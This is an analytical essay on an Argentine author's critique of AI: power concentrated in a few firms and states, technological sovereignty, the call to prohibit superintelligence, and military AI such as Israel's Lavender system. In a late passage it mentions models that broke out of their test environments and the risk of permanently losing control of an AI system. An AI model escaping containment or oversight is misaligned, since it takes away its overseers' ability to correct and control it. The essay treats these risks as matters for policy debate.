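Costa argues that a few companies and two states, the United States and China, hold the data, computing power and capital. She told Santorcuato that the biggest companies operate in every layer of the internet, from submarine cables and cloud servers to devices, software, content and the services that organise it. A person in dispute with Google is expected to sue it alone, which Costa considers a hopelessly unequal contest.

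The evidence on computing supports her. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in their sample and China had 15 per cent. Companies' share of that performance had risen from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent. The sample covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, but it would have to be badly skewed for the true pattern to be the opposite. The strongest public models also come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

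Open-weight models are the main evidence against Costa's argument. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so a university in Buenos Aires can download a model, run it on its own machines and adapt it without asking permission. The best open-weight models are only months behind the leading systems, so nobody keeps a monopoly on a given level of ability for long.

But the best open-weight models are Chinese, so they spread the use of AI more than the power to make it. Developers usually keep the training data private, and they can stop publishing new models at any time. Latam-GPT, for example, a regional model led by the Chilean centre CENIA, was built on Meta's Llama. This let its developers adapt AI to Latin America at modest cost, but it also made them depend on a decision Meta made in California.

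Open models also create a conflict between Costa's aim of democratizing the tools and her aim of permanent monitoring. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can neither see what they do with it nor recall it. According to CyberScoop, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, with attackers using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to others. Monitoring could still work in a hospital or ministry, which can keep records of how it uses a model, but it would not work for everyone with a copy.

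Costa also attributes a political aim to some of the people behind the technology. In Rosario3's *Ante el avance de las IA, la posición del Gobierno* (2026), she warned of a group that sees democracy "as an obstacle". The influential investor Peter Thiel, for one, wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. It would take much more evidence to show that the leading companies share his view. Costa's worry about concentration does not depend on their sharing it, because a company with too much power is a problem for a democracy even if its owners support democracy.

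### Sovereignty and the remedies

For Argentina, this concentration raises the issue of technological sovereignty, a country's ability to decide for itself which technologies it uses and on what terms. Argentina starts from a weak position, ranking sixth in the Latin American AI index behind Chile, Brazil, Uruguay, Colombia and Costa Rica, according to El Cronista's *Del piloto a la escala*. Costa told Rosario3 that the government's position is to take "no precaution", which she finds worrying. "No precaution" is too sweeping, because Argentina's data protection law of 2000 still applies, though it long predates generative AI.

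Making everything at home is not realistic. In November 2026 Xinhua reported the European Commission president's estimate that Europe needs at least 500 billion euros for technological sovereignty, not far below Argentina's annual output. Costa and her colleagues mention a development bank loan of 35 million dollars over five years for Argentina's knowledge exports. In October 2025 OpenAI and the Argentine company Sur Energy signed a letter of intent for a data centre costing up to 25 billion dollars, about 700 times the size of that loan. Such a centre would bring investment but add little to Argentina's sovereignty if OpenAI decided what ran on it.

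Costa's own remedies are more modest, and mostly regional:

- a common legal framework for Latin America, with the means to enforce it
- joint negotiation in international forums, especially over personal data
- a shared policy on natural resources
- teams of specialists in each country who stay in contact with one another
- "bilingual" experts who understand AI's social, political and educational challenges

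She praises Chile's protection of "neurorights", which cover data from the brain. In 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator, Guido Girardi. With such a law, a Latin American court can bind a foreign company. But it took an individual lawsuit, and few people have a former senator's resources, so the case also supports her complaint that people face these companies alone.

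The term "democratize" is less clear. It could mean cheap access, public ownership of models, or a public vote on what developers build, and each would divide the costs differently. *Preguntale a ChatGPT* (2025), an article on generative AI in digital capitalism, calls for a policy of decommodification, which would take the technology at least partly out of the market. Costa does not go that far in the 2023 paper or the conversation with Santorcuato. She does not want workers to lose their jobs for the sake of productivity, but she leaves open how they would receive a share of the gains and who would pay for public alternatives.

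## Superintelligence, war and the dangers she puts first

Costa's latest book, *Vidas artificiales*, moves from the pandemic to the "wars of AI" of its subtitle. The virtualization shock connects the two, because generative AI spread among people who already depended on digital platforms. According to the reviewer Tejada Gómez, Costa wants readers to see AI as a technology with an economic, political and cultural history, rather than as an autonomous intelligence or something that appeared suddenly. Tejada Gómez compares this view with that of Lewis Mumford, an American historian who argued that behind machines there is a social organisation, a "megamachine", that coordinates people's bodies, time and energy.

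If AI has such a history, people can still change its course. The computer scientist Virginia Dignum similarly argues on a Carnegie Council podcast that AI results from deliberate human choices and isn't inevitable. The most disputed of these choices is whether to build a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

### The call for a prohibition

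The extract from the book in Revista Anfibia opens with the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which this American non-profit organisation published on 22 October 2025. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both:

- broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably
- strong public support

The signatories are an unusual mixture. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the prince and his wife Meghan, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), adds the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the papal adviser Paolo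 Benanti. The statement had more than 50,000 signatures when the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The institute has since counted 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

Costa calls this the second warning of its kind. In an open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute had asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. Its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not stop all AI research or affect systems already on the market. No major laboratory paused. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, that July.

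The 2023 letter had a threshold and an end date, while the 2025 statement has conditions instead. A company cannot wait for such a prohibition to expire, but a government would find it harder to apply, because someone would have to decide when scientists agree and what counts as superintelligence. The statement's introduction refers to AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin's definition requires only "most". A system that beat every expert at 60 per cent of tasks would meet only Hardin's definition.

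Developers also cannot know exactly which abilities a training run will produce, so a law would need something measurable, such as the computing power used in training. The EU's AI Act already uses computing power for a milder purpose, presuming that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

In the same announcement, Russell describes the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures and says it is not a ban "in the usual sense". On that reading, the statement resembles the prior approval of medicines, one of Costa's models. But a drug company may make a drug in order to test it, while the signatories want to prohibit making superintelligence.

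### Between alarm and dismissal

In its introduction to the extract, the magazine contrasts the statement with the view that superintelligence is a futuristic fantasy and a self-interested exaggeration. The wording is the magazine's, but the view is common. The Argentine writer Valentín Muro (2026), for example, argues in *¿Todos vamos a morir en manos de la IA?* that every warning about these companies destroying humanity also advertises what they can do. Muro is right that such warnings make the product sound powerful, but they can still be true, as were warnings about nuclear weapons, which also advertised the weapons' power.

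The philosopher Luciano Floridi, one of the sources for Costa's term "metatechnology", is harsher. In the interview *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação* (Instituto Humanitas Unisinos, 2026), he attributes the theory of an AI apocalypse to disinformation, propaganda, interests and greed. Greed might explain why a company talks up the dangers of its own product, but it is a poor explanation for why a retired admiral and several religious leaders would ask governments to prohibit that product.

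The technology writer Santiago Bilinkis is among those in Argentina who are alarmed about superintelligence. Hadad (2026), in *Si creamos una especie o criatura más inteligente que nosotros*, reports that Bilinkis thinks people who create a more intelligent species would be ridiculous to believe they could set its rules. Bilinkis also talked about jobs, disinformation, social manipulation and cyberattacks in the same interview, so a person can evidently worry about both future and present dangers.

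Costa's remark about a road with dangers rather than an abyss places her between these camps. Fernández Irusta also places her between announcements of extraordinary advances and threats of catastrophe. Tejada Gómez finds that she avoids both apocalyptic thinking and technological solutionism, the belief that technology will solve social problems. In this account, nobody knows whether a superintelligence will arrive or what it would do, so the book concentrates on what people can already observe: concentrated wealth, changing work, spreading surveillance, the automated circulation of information, and states that regulate too slowly.

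The extract's epigraph comes from Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist who doubts that language models alone will lead to human-level intelligence but who signed the 2023 letter anyway. Marcus suspects that the AI industry has kept social media companies' unofficial slogan, "move fast and break things", and warns that this time the damage could be much worse. The title, which translates as "Superintelligence and the cloud of smoke", is weak evidence that the extract leans a little towards the sceptics.

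Costa's position between the two camps could still be wrong. It depends on whether visible harms deserve to come first, and war is the strongest example of such a harm.

### AI in war

Tejada Gómez uses the phrase "wars of AI" for the rivalry between the United States, China and large corporations over infrastructure, data, computing power and knowledge. The phrase can also mean wars that armies fight with AI. Costa's language about these is much stronger than her remark about a road with dangers. In November 2026, Los Andes based a headline on her judgement that developing AI for war is "peligrosísimo" (extremely dangerous).

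Recent wars support her view. Domínguez (2025) writes in *La inteligencia artificial en el campo de batalla del siglo XXI* that in Ukraine, autonomous drones fly over the battlefield and artillery systems select and attack targets. Human pilots still flew most of the drones there in 2025, so the change was less complete than this suggests. The Latin American podcast El hilo reports that the United States used an AI model in its military operation in Venezuela, in which more than 80 people died. The death toll does not measure how much the model contributed. The podcast's journalists argue that Latin Americans have particular reason to be afraid, because the military power developing these systems values their lives less.

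Perrow's theory of accidents explains part of the danger. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado aircraft, killing both crew. The battery's computer had classified the plane as an incoming missile, the plane's identification signal had probably failed, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide. Several ordinary faults combined, and nobody had time to work out what was wrong. The Patriot did not use machine learning, so the case shows the danger of speed more than of AI, but armies want AI largely because it is fast.

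The theory is less useful when the harm is intended. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name and knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. On those figures, the list contained some 3,700 mistakes, and one officer could have approved it all in about five working weeks. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for analysts.

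The same officers said their superiors had allowed them to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, which the army also disputed. If the officers were right, people chose that number, and a flawless target list would not have changed it. Costa's question about whose values a system serves fits this case better than her theory of accidents.

The Spanish journalist Elorduy (2025) complains that people tell dystopian stories about future war machines more often than they report what algorithms already do in Gaza and elsewhere. Secrecy is one reason, since armies, unlike air accident investigators, rarely publish their findings. In the Carnegie Council's *Cuando la máquina de guerra decide* (2024), the researcher Brianna Rosen discusses what is and isn't known about Israel's use of AI, and looks for clues in two decades of American drone strikes.

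Costa's proposals have a serious gap. The European law that she and her colleagues prefer as a model for monitoring AI exempts systems built exclusively for military purposes, so it does not cover the use of AI that she calls extremely dangerous. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to check whether new weapons are lawful, but each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result.

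### The rivalry with China

Competition between the United States and China makes both military restraint and a prohibition on superintelligence harder to achieve. In early November 2026, Reuters reported that Donald Trump did not mind "guardrails" on AI, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. This concern has some basis, because Chinese models are only months behind and a six-month pause by American companies alone could erase much of their lead.

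A pause in both countries would avoid that problem, but each government would need to check that the other was complying. In a small precedent for such an agreement, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They gave up little, since neither wanted to hand over that decision, and they set up no inspections. Giving up superintelligence would be a much larger sacrifice for a government that expected a decisive advantage from it.

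### Are present harms the right place to start?

There are good reasons to begin with harms people can already see. Investigators can examine a wrongful arrest or a misdirected drone, find out what failed and test a remedy. They cannot do this with a machine that does not exist. The victims also need help now, and Argentina can do most about harms in its own hospitals and ministries.

But advanced AI is becoming a question for the present too. Jaffe and Sherburn reported in *TasteVal* (October 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 chose AI research experiments more efficiently than human experts did.

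Choosing experiments is only one part of research, and the effect on overall progress is less clear. According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. At the end of November, however, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. People can already observe AI's growing share in AI research, though this does not prove that superintelligence is near. Tejada Gómez gives the same reason, that people can already observe them, for the book's attention to wealth, work and surveillance, so AI's part in AI research belongs on that list too.

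Costa's theory gives her another reason to consider future dangers. Her benchmark of one accident per million operations works for airlines because they operate millions of flights and correct faults between crashes. If people permanently lost control of an AI system, they would have no chance to correct the fault. Perrow rejected some technologies for roughly this reason, and Costa's first definition of the Tecnoceno includes people not yet born. She can reasonably doubt that a superintelligence will arrive, but its absence so far is a weak reason for putting it second.

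Legislators also need time. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only in August 2026. Hardin reports that leading experts expect superintelligence in less than ten years. If they are even roughly right, a government that waited for the first clear harm would have to work much faster than the EU did.

### One set of institutions or two?

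The two agendas compete for attention less than one might expect. Hoes and Gilardi ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants who read headlines about AI catastrophes still worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophes. But a parliament has limited time and might still have to choose which bill to debate first.

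Several of Costa's proposals, including licences for developers, independent testing and a permanent team of accident investigators, would help both with a biased hiring program and with models that break out of their test environments, as some did in 2026. A prohibition on superintelligence would also require inspectors who know where the largest computing centres are and what runs on them, in China as well as the United States. A family that a welfare office had wrongly accused of fraud would need a court, because those inspectors could not help them.

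The statement's second condition, public support, is closest to Costa's interest in who decides. The institute's evidence for it so far is a poll of Americans, in which 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent supported the present, unregulated development of AI. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded from the 5 per cent figure that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". This does not follow, because people can reject the absence of rules without rejecting the race. The signatories also do not specify which public has to agree, although a superintelligence would affect Argentines as well as Americans.
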